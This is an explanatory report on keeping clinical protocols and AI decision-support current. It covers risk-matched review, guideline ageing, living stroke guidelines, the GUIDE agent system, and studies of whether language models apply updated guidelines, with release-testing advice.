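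The longest waits come before a committee reviews anything. The Singapore hospitals began revising their alerts about 42 months after the record system went live, because they had no staff available earlier. Ng and colleagues cite other organisations that took 6 to 15 months, and one that took up to 13 years. They estimate that the revision saved 3,600 hours of staff time a year. If there were as many surplus alerts from the start, staff lost about 12,600 hours to them during the wait.

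Some committees are much quicker. A committee member at NCH Healthcare, an American health system, told Healthcare IT News (*How NCH Healthcare reduced alert burden with more meaningful CDS*) that the committee built its custom alerts together during one-hour meetings, which saved the IT staff time. An alert built in a meeting still needs testing afterwards, but nobody has to pass a request between departments and wait for questions to come back.

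### Matching the review to the risk

The formula gives different results for different kinds of change, which is a reason not to send them all through the same process. The table uses the example's values except where noted.

| Kind of change | Values | Harm prevented by review | Benefit lost to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit that could do serious harm | H = 10 | 102 | 50.8 |
| Minor edit | H = 3 | 30.6 | 50.8 |
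| Minor edit that could silence a warning | H = 3, T = 850 | 433.5 | 50.8 |
| Repair of a dangerous fault | H = 10, B = 10 | 102 | 508 |
| The same repair, with one-day review and a second hearing within a week | H = 10, B = 10, D = 1, L = 7 | 102 | 12.8 |

A minor edit can go live straight away and be reviewed later if people would notice a mistake and could undo it. The Massachusetts lead-testing alert was off for the 850 days listed in the next row, so a change that might silence a warning needs review beforehand even if it looks trivial.

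For urgent repairs, a one-day review with a quick second hearing for refusals is better than letting the responsible doctor make the change without review. It is also better than an ordinary 30-day review, which would do far more harm than good. Even if the hurried reviewer caught only about 11% of wrong repairs, the one-day review would do more good than harm, provided that it didn't turn down more good ones. NHS Pathways aims for roughly this with its 24-hour limit for the most dangerous faults. A hospital could keep two experts on call to review urgent repairs and have the full committee examine the repairs at its next meeting.

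It is safer to choose the review route for a change by what the change could do than by how routine it looks. The D-dimer proposal was submitted as a routine request, but its wording would have cleared patients who needed scans. The choice should take into account how many patients the change affects, whether it can remove a warning or a test, and how soon a mistake would be noticed. Software can work out some of this from the rule itself.

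It also helps to ask proposers about their own doubts. *Epidemiological evaluation of concordance between initial diagnosis and central pathology review* covers French patients with sarcoma, a cancer of bone or soft tissue. Expert reviewers completely disagreed with the original diagnosis in 28.2% of cases where the pathologist had asked for a second opinion, and in 9.6% of cases where they hadn't. Doubt was a good signal, but in 17 of the 70 complete disagreements the pathologist hadn't asked for a second opinion. A hospital that lets confident experts use the fast route should therefore still pick some of their changes at random for a full review.

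## How a protocol is kept current as medical practice changes

Clinicians' corrections rarely reveal that the evidence has changed. If a new trial shows that a cut-off is too high, doctors who haven't read it will keep agreeing with the software. Someone therefore has to follow new evidence and check the protocol against it.

### How fast guidance ages

Researchers use survival analysis to measure how quickly guidelines go out of date. They record how long each guideline lasts before new evidence overtakes it, and allow for the ones that are still valid when the study ends. Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001) did this for 17 guidelines from a US government agency in *Validity of the agency for healthcare research and quality clinical practice guidelines*. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers couldn't decide about the last. They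 estimated that half of such guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years and a tenth after 3.6, and advised reassessing guidelines every three years.

Systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question and supply much of the evidence for guidelines, last about as long. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 of them and found that a median of 5.5 years passed before some sign appeared that a review needed updating. But 15% showed such a sign within a year of publication, and 7% already had one on the day they were published. Only 4% showed one within a year of the end of their literature search. The date of the last search is therefore a better guide to a protocol's age than its publication date.

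Averages for whole guidelines can also mislead, because a single outdated recommendation can make a protocol wrong. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* covers 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines. After four or five years, 25 of them (22%) potentially needed an update. If a protocol draws on ten recommendations like these, and they age independently, the chance that at least one potentially needs an update by then is about 92% (1 − 0.78¹⁰).

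A newer study, *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024), tracked 1,182 recommendations from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE changed or withdrew it, but the median for recommendations about diagnosis was 368 days. COVID-19 changed unusually fast. Many of the recommendations also ended at about the same age, presumably because NICE withdrew or merged whole guidelines, so the figures partly reflect how NICE organizes its guidelines.

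Recommendations that rested on committee consensus lasted 739 days, compared with 321 for those that rested on quantitative studies. A new trial can expose an outdated recommendation that rests on older trials, but there may be nothing to contradict an outdated opinion, so the difference doesn't mean that opinions stay true for longer. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* examines 76 cardiology guidelines, in which 46% of recommendations rest on opinion.

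### Deciding when to revise

The simplest arrangement is a fixed review date. *Retiring a clinical guideline* (2025), from Ireland's health standards authority, HIQA, reports that most guideline handbooks require a decision to update, refresh or retire a guideline about five to ten years after publication. Shekelle and colleagues estimate that roughly half of guidelines would be out of date near the start of that period. Because updates take time, *European Society for Paediatric Gastroenterology, Hepatology and Nutrition/North American Society for Pediatric*, a constipation guideline, calls for its update to be commissioned within three years so that the new version can appear within five.

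Earlier review dates waste effort on guidelines that haven't aged. NICE's *Interim process and methods guide for the clinical guideline updates* (2013) reported that only about one in seven guidelines needed a substantive update after three years, although small areas of others did. Setting one date for a whole guideline also raises the question of how many recommendations would have to be invalid before the whole guideline needed updating. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* illustrates this problem with a heart failure guideline that has 37 recommendations.

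Literature surveillance means continually searching for new studies and responding to what turns up. The volume of results makes this difficult. An exhaustive search for the four Spanish guidelines retrieved 39,136 references, and the researchers found 69 that could change a recommendation in their sample. If the recommendations outside the sample were similar, about one in 250 of the references retrieved could change a recommendation.

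Programmes cope by searching more narrowly. The Australian stroke guidelines use a single monthly search of PubMed, limited to systematic reviews and randomised trials, according to *Evidence surveillance for a living clinical guideline* (2025). The search retrieves about 400 records a month, and the team passes a sixth of them to the expert panels. Checks against two other databases suggested that it missed little of importance. The filter would work less well for a diagnostic protocol, since studies of diagnostic tests often aren't randomised. ADJUST-PE, the study behind the age-adjusted D-dimer cut-off, wasn't randomised, so the search would have missed it until a systematic review included it.

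Some events should prompt a revision regardless of the review schedule. McFarlane and colleagues list a directly relevant new study, a substantial change in policy or law, the withdrawal of a drug or a significant safety warning, and data showing that the disease itself has changed. A new test can also prompt one. *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension* describes a guideline published while evidence on a blood test for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, was still changing. Its writers expected to need updates within two years but lacked the money to revise it continually.

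Triggers work only if somebody connects the event to the rule it affects. When Mayo Clinic ended universal masking, nobody seems to have asked which alerts depended on everyone wearing a mask. Triggers also miss slow changes, such as a shift in the kind of patients a clinic sees.

Reports from clinicians are good for finding unclear wording but not for learning about new evidence. At NICE, users' comments on a new recommendation often prompted small editorial changes.

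A hospital that follows a national guideline can leave most of the literature searching to the guideline's developers. It still has to watch for local changes that could affect the protocol, such as new laboratory equipment, because the developers won't know about them.

### Living guidelines

A living guideline is revised one recommendation at a time as evidence arrives. NICE tried a forerunner of this approach in 2013. Until then, NICE usually had to recruit a new expert group and define the scope of its work to update even two or three recommendations. In the pilot, a standing committee of 15 to 18 voting members, up to five of them topic specialists, met for two days every quarter. The committee drafted changes at one meeting, NICE consulted the public for four weeks, and the committee normally settled the wording at the next meeting.

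The pilot saved time by keeping to questions that the guideline already covered. It also excluded complicated questions, including those about diagnosis that would significantly affect the rest of the treatment pathway, as many important diagnostic changes do. NICE was wary of revising guidance too often, because hospitals struggle to implement guidance that keeps changing. It replaced the pilot's rules with a new manual in 2015.

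The Australian stroke guidelines, which also cover New Zealand, have been living since 2018. STARDIT's *Australian and New Zealand Living Clinical Guidelines for Stroke Management* (2026), an entry in a public register of projects, sets out how a change happens:

1. Staff run the monthly search and discard irrelevant records.
2. Two members of an expert working group read each potentially relevant study in full. They do this at least every six months, or sooner if staff think it urgent.
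3. The group adds the study's results to the evidence summary and judges whether the evidence has changed substantially. If it hasn't, the recommendation stays and gets the label "Updated evidence, no change in recommendations".
4. If it has, clinicians and two to four people with experience of the topic, such as stroke survivors, draft a new recommendation. A steering committee has to approve it.
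5. For a major change, the public has at least four weeks to comment, and Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council has to consider the result. The programme only notifies the council of minor changes.
6. Staff publish the recommendation online with a label marking it as new or updated. Readers can look up every earlier version.

Step 3 relies on judgement, but a programme could instead use a fixed threshold, such as the one in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, which counted a change in statistical significance, or a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect, as a signal to update. For a diagnostic protocol, the threshold might be a limit on the share of sick patients the protocol misses.

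"Living" updates also involve delays. A study that just misses one round of full reading could wait six months for the next. A major change then needs a consultation, for which the programme aims to allow six to eight weeks.

Turner, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?*, collected 57 assessments of stroke topics from 33 experts. The experts wanted continual updating in 86% of the assessments, but they wanted monthly searches in only 5%, and they most often chose a yearly interval. Most new studies did not change the recommendations. The guideline programme had added studies to 40 of the 44 topics assessed, but had changed the recommendations for only eight, with revisions under way for six more. It added 41 studies on spasticity without changing the advice, while ten on clot-dissolving treatment led to a change. A sensible programme would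 search often where a single trial could change treatment, and yearly where small trials keep confirming each other.

*Feasibility of national living guideline methods* (Hill, English and colleagues, 2022) estimates that reading abstracts takes about 16 hours a month. The rest of the work takes much more effort. The pilot had five project staff, equivalent to 2.5 full-time posts, and 108 volunteer clinical experts (Hibbert, 2024, *Can living guidelines be made and if so will they be used*).

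The Stroke Foundation, the charity that runs the programme, has paid for it from donations since 2024 and says it can no longer do so. In its *Federal Pre-budget Submission 2026–27*, the foundation asked the Australian government for A$405,000 a year. The programme has produced 78 new or updated recommendations since 2018, about ten a year. At that rate, each would cost roughly A$40,000, not counting volunteers' time. The May budget contained no dedicated money for stroke, according to the foundation's *Federal Budget misses opportunity to tackle one of Australia’s biggest killers* (2026).

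The charity cites an economic evaluation that found a return of $21 for every dollar invested. It also reports a 99% reduction in the time from research to bedside, which is hard to believe. If the delay used to be five years, a 99% reduction would leave about 18 days, less than the minimum consultation for a major change.

Clinicians seem to like living guidelines. In Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues (2024), *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?*, 69% of users said they trusted the living version more than the old one, and 66% said they were more likely to follow it. But only 178 of the 18,240 people on the mailing list answered any of the questions, and they were presumably the most enthusiastic. Over half of the developers said the living approach had increased their workload.

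### GUIDE: AI agents draft the update

Most of that work is searching, reading and copying out numbers, so AI is a natural tool to try. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou that takes a clinical question through seven steps. The system defines the question, writes a review protocol, searches the literature, selects studies, extracts their data, grades the evidence and drafts a recommendation.

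Human experts check the question and the protocol before the search begins. From the search to the grading, two AI agents that run on different language models do the same work separately. Another agent compares their results and calls in a human expert when they disagree. In a search, they disagree if their record totals differ by more than 30%, or if fewer than half of all the records found appear in both sets. In the last step, a panel of agents plays roles such as clinician, health economist and patient, and the human experts make the final decision.

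The researchers tested GUIDE on a question that NICE had marked for updating, about which artificial lenses best allow both near and distance vision after cataract surgery. Two specialists worked with GUIDE while a separate team did the same job without it.

| | With GUIDE | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 192 minutes, including 65 of experts' time | 23 days |
| Studies included | 27 | 25 |
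| Average rating of the recommendation, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.87 |
| Specialists who agreed with it | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | 11 of 15 (73.3%) |

Both teams replaced NICE's 2017 advice not to offer multifocal lenses with advice to consider them. The 15 specialists who rated the recommendations didn't know which was which, and only two of them agreed with the 2017 version. The ratings of the two new versions didn't differ by a statistically significant amount, but a panel of 15 could easily miss a real difference.

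Comparing minutes with days exaggerates the saving a little, because the 23 days include nights and breaks. Even counting only working hours, the human team took 138 hours to select studies, extract data and grade evidence, while the specialists using GUIDE spent about 50 minutes on those steps. Some of the remaining saving came from involving fewer people. The human team's eight-member committee, which included a lay member, deliberated for three days, while GUIDE's panel had two human specialists and a simulated patient. Neither team held a public consultation, which would have added at least four weeks at NICE in 2013.

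The experts corrected some serious omissions by GUIDE, such as leaving costs out of the outcomes to consider. GUIDE's first search returned 9,740 records, so the specialists narrowed it.

To find out how much the safeguards contributed, Lin and colleagues also ran GUIDE as a single agent, with no expert and no comparison. They used 12 questions from NICE's eye guidelines and treated NICE's own work as the right answer.

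| | Full system | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| NICE's studies that it included | 88.85% | 79.80% |
| Included studies that NICE had also included | 84.60% | 66.09% |
| Data extracted correctly | 98.02% | 85.30% |
| Risk-of-bias judgements that matched | 82.80% | 69.54% |
| Ratings of certainty that matched | 86.06% | 68.78% |
| Recommendations exactly consistent with NICE's | 83.33% | 50.00% |

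The single agent was poor at noticing what a paper left out. For example, if a trial report mentioned "sealed" envelopes, the agent tended to accept that the researchers had properly hidden which treatment came next, while experts saw that the report lacked the necessary details.

These losses aren't all due to removing the experts, because the second agent and the comparison were also removed. The fall from 83% to 50% in the last row probably comes from replacing the panel of agents with one agent, since experts took no part in the final deliberation in either version of that test and each step started from NICE's own materials.

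Even the full system left out about one in nine of NICE's studies. All of its extraction errors on the eye questions were missing numbers, and nobody was alerted to them because the comparison reveals only disagreements between the agents. On 20 questions from other specialties, extraction accuracy was only 81%. A hospital could reduce the risk of undetected errors by having a person check a random sample of the items on which the agents agree. The two models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, date from early 2025, and current ones would presumably make fewer mistakes.

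### Connecting each rule to its source

A revised guideline doesn't help patients until someone updates the software. In the order-set case described earlier, the hospital hadn't updated its order set after the guideline changed. Publishers don't make such lapses easy to avoid. Ghazal, Khabsa and colleagues (2026) found that only 12% of guideline organisations specified how they highlight changes, and only 5% specified how they notify users.

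A hospital can protect itself by recording which recommendation each rule rests on, including the version and date, any local departure from it, and who is responsible for the rule. When a recommendation changes, software can then list everything that depends on it. Suppose a hospital's protocol for pre-eclampsia uses two numbered recommendations, 4 on blood pressure and 12 on the new blood test, and the guideline's developers revise number 12. (The numbers and the hospital are invented.)

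| Item in the hospital's software | Rests on | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for high blood pressure in pregnancy | Recommendation 4 | No |
| Prompt to order the blood test | Recommendation 12 | Yes |
| Referral rule that uses the test result | The prompt above | Yes, indirectly |
| Instructions for a language model assistant | Recommendations 4 and 12 | Yes |
| Stored case for regression tests | Recommendations 4 and 12 | Yes |

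The referral rule is easy to forget because it doesn't mention the recommendation. The stored case needs checking because its expected answer may now be wrong, as with the locked test set described earlier. A flag should lead to a review rather than an automatic edit, since the new recommendation may need new data or a different cut-off for the local laboratory. (Whether a language model follows its revised instructions is a separate problem.)

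Making the record also reveals rules with no source. No guideline revision will prompt a review of these rules, so each needs a named owner and a fixed review date.

### When a national update meets a local difference

Hospitals often have good reasons to depart from a national protocol. Penda's clinics, for example, couldn't perform some of the tests that AI Consult called for. A hospital's patients may also be more or less likely to have a disease, which changes how often a positive test result is right. If a test detects 90% of people with a disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it, 69% of positive results are right when 20% of the patients tested have the disease, but only 16% are right when 2% have it. Where the disease is that rare, doctors may reasonably want a second test before treating anyone.

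When a national protocol changes, a hospital that has adapted it may need to combine the update with its own version. Suppose a small hospital has no CT scanner at night, so it transfers patients with head injuries who need a scan under the national protocol. A national update then adds a new group of patients who need scans. The hospital should adopt the new list of patients and keep the transfer. If it installed the update unchanged, staff would be told to order scans they can't do, and if it kept its old version, the new group wouldn't be transferred.

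This is much easier if the hospital stores its local changes separately from the national text, with the reason for each. Someone can then compare the old national version, the new one and the local one. Local changes that the update doesn't affect can stay. If the update changes the same step, the committee has to decide whether the local reason still holds. For example, if the hospital buys a night scanner, it should remove the transfer rule.

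Doctors' preference alone isn't enough reason for a hospital to make an exception to the protocol. A useful test is whether another hospital with the same patients, equipment and staff ought to make the same exception.

### When common practice is a reason to revise

Doctors sometimes change their practice before any guideline changes, and they then override the old advice more often. This is a good reason to review the protocol, but it doesn't establish what the protocol should be. In the cataract study, both teams added a newer type of lens to the question, and the human team did so partly because the lens had become common in practice. They then examined the trials before recommending anything.

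*Developing clinical practice guidelines* lists new evidence, changes in how people value the outcomes, and changes in available resources among the reasons to update a guideline. If clinicians have adopted a new habit for a reason like these, the protocol should probably change too. The end of masking at Mayo Clinic was a policy change, which justified reviewing the alert without a trial. But when emergency doctors order more tests for ten days after seeing a clot, only their recent experience has changed.

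Popularity is especially weak evidence if the software helped to create it, because doctors who follow a protocol's advice appear in the records to agree with it. Popularity can also come from marketing, or from one respected department whose trainees take its habits to other hospitals. A committee can ask the people who have changed their practice what persuaded them and check that source. If they can't name a source, the committee can leave the protocol unchanged and set a date to review it again.

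A protocol sometimes has to change even when the new practice may be no better than the old one. If laboratories replace a test with one that is no more accurate, a rule that depends on the old test will still stop working. The committee then has to find a cut-off for the new test, and shouldn't assume that the old cut-off still applies.

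## Whether an updated guideline changes the AI's advice

The American guideline on high blood pressure changed in 2025. For mildly raised pressure (130–139 over 80–89), the old version recommended medication if the patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was at least 10%. The new version lowers the cut-off to 7.5% and replaces the calculator that doctors use to estimate the risk. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 57-year-old man whose risk is 8.4%. The old guideline recommended only lifestyle changes for him, and the new one adds medication.

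If a hospital's software runs on fixed rules, a programmer changes 10 to 7.5 and installs the new calculator. The software then recommends medication for this man every time. It applies the edit exactly, even if the edit is a mistake.

The language model learned the old cut-off from many guidelines, articles and exam questions, and stores it across weights that also encode much else, so there is no single "10" that anyone could change. Giving the model the new guideline adds a second influence on its answers without removing the first.

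In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how strong the first influence is. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points that had changed between two versions of a guideline, with one option from each version. Without any documents to consult, GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the outdated advice 15%. The much smaller Llama 3.2 chose them 54% and 27% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended, probably because new guidance appears in fewer documents than old guidance. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model has learned a guideline just because the guideline came out before that date.

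### Three ways to update a language model

People can supply the new text with each question, train the model further, or edit the facts stored in it.

| Way of updating | What changes | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the new text | The prompt or the document collection | Old advice in the weights, superseded copies in the collection, and questions for which the search misses the new text |
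| Further training | Many of the weights | Old advice when the question takes a different form, and damage to earlier updates |
| Editing stored facts | A few weights, or a separate memory | Old advice on related questions, and damage to neighbouring facts |

Supplying the guideline's text is the easiest way to update the AI, and the easiest to reverse. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* reports that retrieval from a German surgical guideline cut invented content from 42% to 4%, although accuracy improved mainly in the weaker models. If the collection contains two versions of a guideline, a search may well return the wrong one, because they cover the same topic in nearly the same words. *ARCagent* (2026) points out that standard retrieval doesn't check whether its sources contradict each other. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi,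 Mirabi and colleagues (2025) gave five models research abstracts to help them answer questions about medicines. Contradictions between similar abstracts made the answers less accurate and less consistent.

Further training and editing aim to change the old advice itself. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) compared 12 updating methods on five small models, using 283 findings about cancer treatments published from 2025 onwards. They first asked the question each update directly answered, such as whether one drug combination was better than another. They then reworded the question, reversed the order of the treatments, made it open-ended, and finally asked for a treatment recommendation without mentioning the comparison.

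On average, further training raised scores by 49 percentage points on the original question, 36 on the reworded one and 19 on the reversed one. It barely helped with the open questions or the recommendations. A model could therefore pass a quiz on the new guideline and still give doctors the old advice. Each new round of training also erased much of the gain from earlier rounds, typically 20 to 30 points.

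Editing the weights directly worked worse. One method gained 21 points on the original question and another lost 9, and both substantially damaged the model's knowledge of other cancers. Methods that keep new facts in a separate memory did less damage, but some worked only when the question matched the stored wording. *MedREK* (2025) notes that most editing methods in medicine handle one fact at a time, whereas a revised guideline usually changes several.

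Retrieval did almost no damage in these tests, but the basic version put the right document in its top three results only about 40% of the time. When Thede and colleagues supplied the right evidence directly, scores rose by 20 to 50 points on every kind of question, including the recommendations.

An update can also worsen a model's answers on topics far from the update itself. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, updated the small model Qwen3-4B with new cancer guidance, then tested it on cancer staging and on clinicians' general questions. One editing method raised staging accuracy from 57.6% to 63.8% but lowered the score on general questions from 0.247 to 0.099. The best form of further training improved both, to 64.8% and 0.263. Even basic retrieval, which only supplies text to the model, lowered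 the general score to 0.177 while raising staging accuracy to 59.6%.

Most hospitals that rent a commercial model can't edit its weights. How well the model uses the new text it is given matters most to them.

### ChronoEvo: models that already have the new evidence

In October, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) introduced ChronoEvo, a test of whether an updated guideline changes an AI's advice, in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They used GPT-5 to find recommendations that had changed in guideline histories collected by Guan and colleagues. After a separate check, also by GPT-5, 1,709 changes remained from 308 guideline revisions, an average of between five and six per revision.

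The 12 kinds of change are additions (541), diagnostic changes (177), procedure changes (164), dose or schedule changes (152), changes to the strength or certainty of a recommendation (149), threshold changes (116), wider patient groups (104), monitoring changes (76), removals (75), replacements (73), narrower patient groups (65) and others (17).

Each of 14 models received the topic, the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and had to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 then judged the answers on three measures:

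- recognition, which means that the answer reflects the main direction or meaning of the change;
- clinical correctness, which means that the answer is consistent with the new recommendation;
- full incorporation, which means that the answer includes every clinically important part of the change, such as the patients it applies to, the cut-offs, the doses and the strength of the recommendation.

For the blood pressure guideline, "start medication at a lower risk than before" would count as recognition. "Start medication at a risk of 7.5%" might also count as correct, but it would be incomplete without the new calculator.

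| Model | Recognition | Clinical correctness | Full incorporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma-27B (trained for medicine) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B (main test model) | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

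Full incorporation is a much stricter standard than recognition, so some gap between them was inevitable. Clinical correctness is a better guide to possible harm. About one in twelve of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers was clinically wrong, even though it was the strongest model tested and was not asked to find the guideline or work out which version applied.

Newer models will probably score higher. The detailed results below come from Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. They are more useful for learning which mistakes to look for than for estimating how often a current commercial model makes them.

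Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1%, compared with 72.0% of removals. A replacement is more demanding, since the answer has to drop the old advice and also get every condition of the new advice right. (The differences across all 12 kinds taken together could be due to chance, but the one between replacements and removals probably isn't.)

Old advice persisted in 5.9% of the answers. This happened most often after the guideline changed a recommendation's strength or certainty (10.7%), or widened (10.6%) or narrowed (9.2%) the group of patients, compared with 3.0% after additions. Changes to procedures also carried a higher risk than additions after Zeng and colleagues adjusted for differences such as text length. In all these revisions, much of the old recommendation is still right, which may make the outdated part more likely to persist. Doctors may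 also struggle to notice such errors, because the answer names the right test or drug but applies it to the wrong patients.

Two surgeons who didn't know GPT-5's verdicts checked 300 of the answers. The sample included 50 extra answers from selected kinds of change, such as replacements. The surgeons judged that 277 answers recognised the change, 156 fully incorporated it and 238 were clinically correct. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically wrong. The other 83 left something out but were consistent with the new guidance, so a committee shouldn't treat every omission as dangerous.

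Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to give the updated evidence priority over the old recommendation. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, and the share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%. Full incorporation rose from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction is easy to add, so it's worth including, but it won't make up for a missing exception or cut-off.

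### The Google and BMJ study

The man with the 8.4% risk comes from a November study by Google researchers in partnership with BMJ, which publishes the clinical reference BMJ Best Practice. Bergamaschi and colleagues used Gemini models to turn 436 of the reference's monographs, each about one condition, into patient scenarios. In 630 of the scenarios, the right answer depended on advice that had changed between December 2025 and September 2026. Seven Gemini models wrote a plan for each patient, and one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded the plans on a four-point scale. A plan counted as adherent only if it got the top grade.

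| What the model had besides the scenario | Average adherence to the updated advice |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.9% |
| Web search results | 75.5% |
| The revised monograph | 85.9% |
| The superseded monograph | Lower than with nothing, for all seven models |

The models largely followed whatever text they received, which explains the results in the last two rows. This helps when a hospital supplies the right monograph, but one forgotten copy of the old version can do more harm than supplying no text.

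The models had similar trouble with national differences. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 pairs of scenarios on which the US and international editions disagree. One concerns a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a low cardiovascular risk, who should start a statin under the US edition but not under the international one. Without documents, adherence averaged about 69% on the US versions and 58% on the international ones. Web search added 4.2 points to the international figure. Giving the models the right monograph raised it to 77%, still below the 82% they reached on US scenarios with the US monograph.

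Some of these errors would be hard for a British doctor to notice, because the models' advice might include NHS pathways or a 999 call but still be based on American criteria.

The amount of text the model receives also affects its adherence. On a separate set of 3,200 general scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash was adherent 83.1% of the time with no documents, 92.4% with the whole relevant monograph and 96.2% with only the relevant section. In one scenario about suspected late Lyme disease, the guideline allows only one of two antibody types in the confirmatory test once symptoms have lasted more than four weeks. The model followed this rule when it had only the section but ordered both types when it had the whole monograph. A section can be too narrow, however. In a scenario about Crohn's disease, the model had only the section on investigations and missed the antibiotics listed under treatment.

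The software first has to find the right monograph, which is hardest when the diagnosis is unknown. Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to five titles from the catalogue, and it included the right one in 97.3% of treatment scenarios but only 56.1% of diagnostic ones. It may therefore be safer for a diagnostic protocol to select the text by symptom, which is how NHS Pathways organises its questions.

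Google tested its own models with its own grader. The grader agreed exactly with doctors on 89% of 200 plans. The researchers had tuned it on those plans, which came from the general scenarios, so its accuracy on updated and regional advice is less certain. Doctors also find guidelines hard to follow in full. Nine primary care doctors working without AI followed them in 50.5% of the same 200 scenarios, though more than half of those scenarios were outside routine clinic work.

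### A release test for a revised guideline

Averages over hundreds of topics can't establish whether one hospital's assistant applies one revised guideline. The review committee has to test that before release.

To test whether an updated guideline changes the AI's advice, reviewers first need patient cases for which the old and new guidelines give different answers. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* describes five such cases for chronic hepatitis B, based on differences between the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines. GPT-4, now long superseded, was consistent with the new guideline 51% of the time when it was not given the guideline's text and 91% of the time when it was.

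As in any regression test, the committee also needs patients whose advice should stay the same. The table shows a possible set of test patients for the blood pressure guideline. All have a pressure of 135 over 85, and all except the man with the 8.4% risk are invented.

| Test patient | Old guideline | New guideline | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 6.9% on both calculators | Lifestyle changes only | Lifestyle changes only | The model now recommends medication too readily |
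| Risk of exactly 7.5% on both | Lifestyle changes only | Medication too | The model reads "at least" as "above" |
| Risk of 8.4% on the new calculator, 8.1% on the old | Lifestyle changes only | Medication too | The old cut-off persists |
| Risk of 12% on both | Medication too | Medication too | The update has spoiled advice that was right |
| Risk of 6% on the new calculator, 11% on the old | Medication too | Lifestyle changes only | The model combines the new cut-off with the old calculator |
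| Risk of 5% on both, with diabetes | Medication too | Medication too | The model overlooks an exception |

The patient with an 11% risk on the old calculator is easy to overlook. Because the cut-off has fallen, people will expect the revision to put more patients on medication, but this patient needed it under the old guideline and does not need it yet under the new one. A model that had picked up only half of the revision would get this patient wrong and the other five right.

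The test should use notes like those clinicians type, with the risk figure somewhere in the middle. Asking the model to state the new cut-off isn't enough, because the models in the study by Thede and colleagues often stated a fact correctly when asked directly but then failed to use it in a recommendation. The committee should also test the stored cases from earlier corrections, the equivalent of cornerstone cases, and some patients with unrelated problems.

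Each case also needs several runs. If the model gives the old advice in one run out of ten, a single run misses the fault 90% of the time. Five runs, the number Bergamaschi and colleagues used, catch it 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and 20 runs catch it 88% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true error rate for a case is below 5%, the committee would need 59 runs without an error. That many is probably worthwhile only where the old advice could seriously harm someone. Repeating one case can't replace testing different patients, since a model may be consistently right about one patient but wrong about another.

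A language model can do the first round of marking. In ChronoEvo, GPT-5 agreed with the surgeons about clinical correctness on 89.7% of the 300 answers, but it passed more of them for completeness (57.3%, compared with the surgeons' 52.0%). Clinicians should therefore read all the failures and a sample of the passes. The marking key also has to be current. Huang and colleagues found that updating lowered their best model's score from 32.7 to 23.2 on a lung cancer test with outdated answers.

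If the assistant keeps misapplying the cut-off, the hospital can use ordinary software to compare 8.4 with 7.5 and give the model the result to explain.

### When the vendor replaces the model

Passing the test is only weak evidence that the next version of the model will pass. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompt or the retrieval method changes, or the document collection changes substantially.

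A hospital may not know that the model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers can update a hosted model without changing its address. The name may also stay the same, as with the July and October 2024 releases of Claude 3.5, for which *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports different performance. Even if its contract requires notice of changes, the hospital should run a few of the test cases every day in case the provider fails to give notice.

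Updates to consumer chatbots have already changed medical answers. According to *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, between April 2024 and March 2025 Gemini changed its answers to seven of 12 scenarios, Copilot to five and ChatGPT to four. Some of the new answers were closer to the guideline and others were further from it.

A better overall score can hide such losses, as it did for the autumn version of the X-ray program described earlier. A new model that gets 94 of 100 test cases right, up from 90, may have corrected nine of the old model's errors but missed five cases the old model got right. Sheng and Lu (2026) call these losses "negative flips" in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They tried to predict the flips from measures such as the new model's confidence, but no single measure worked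 best for every task and update. The committee therefore has to compare the two versions case by case.

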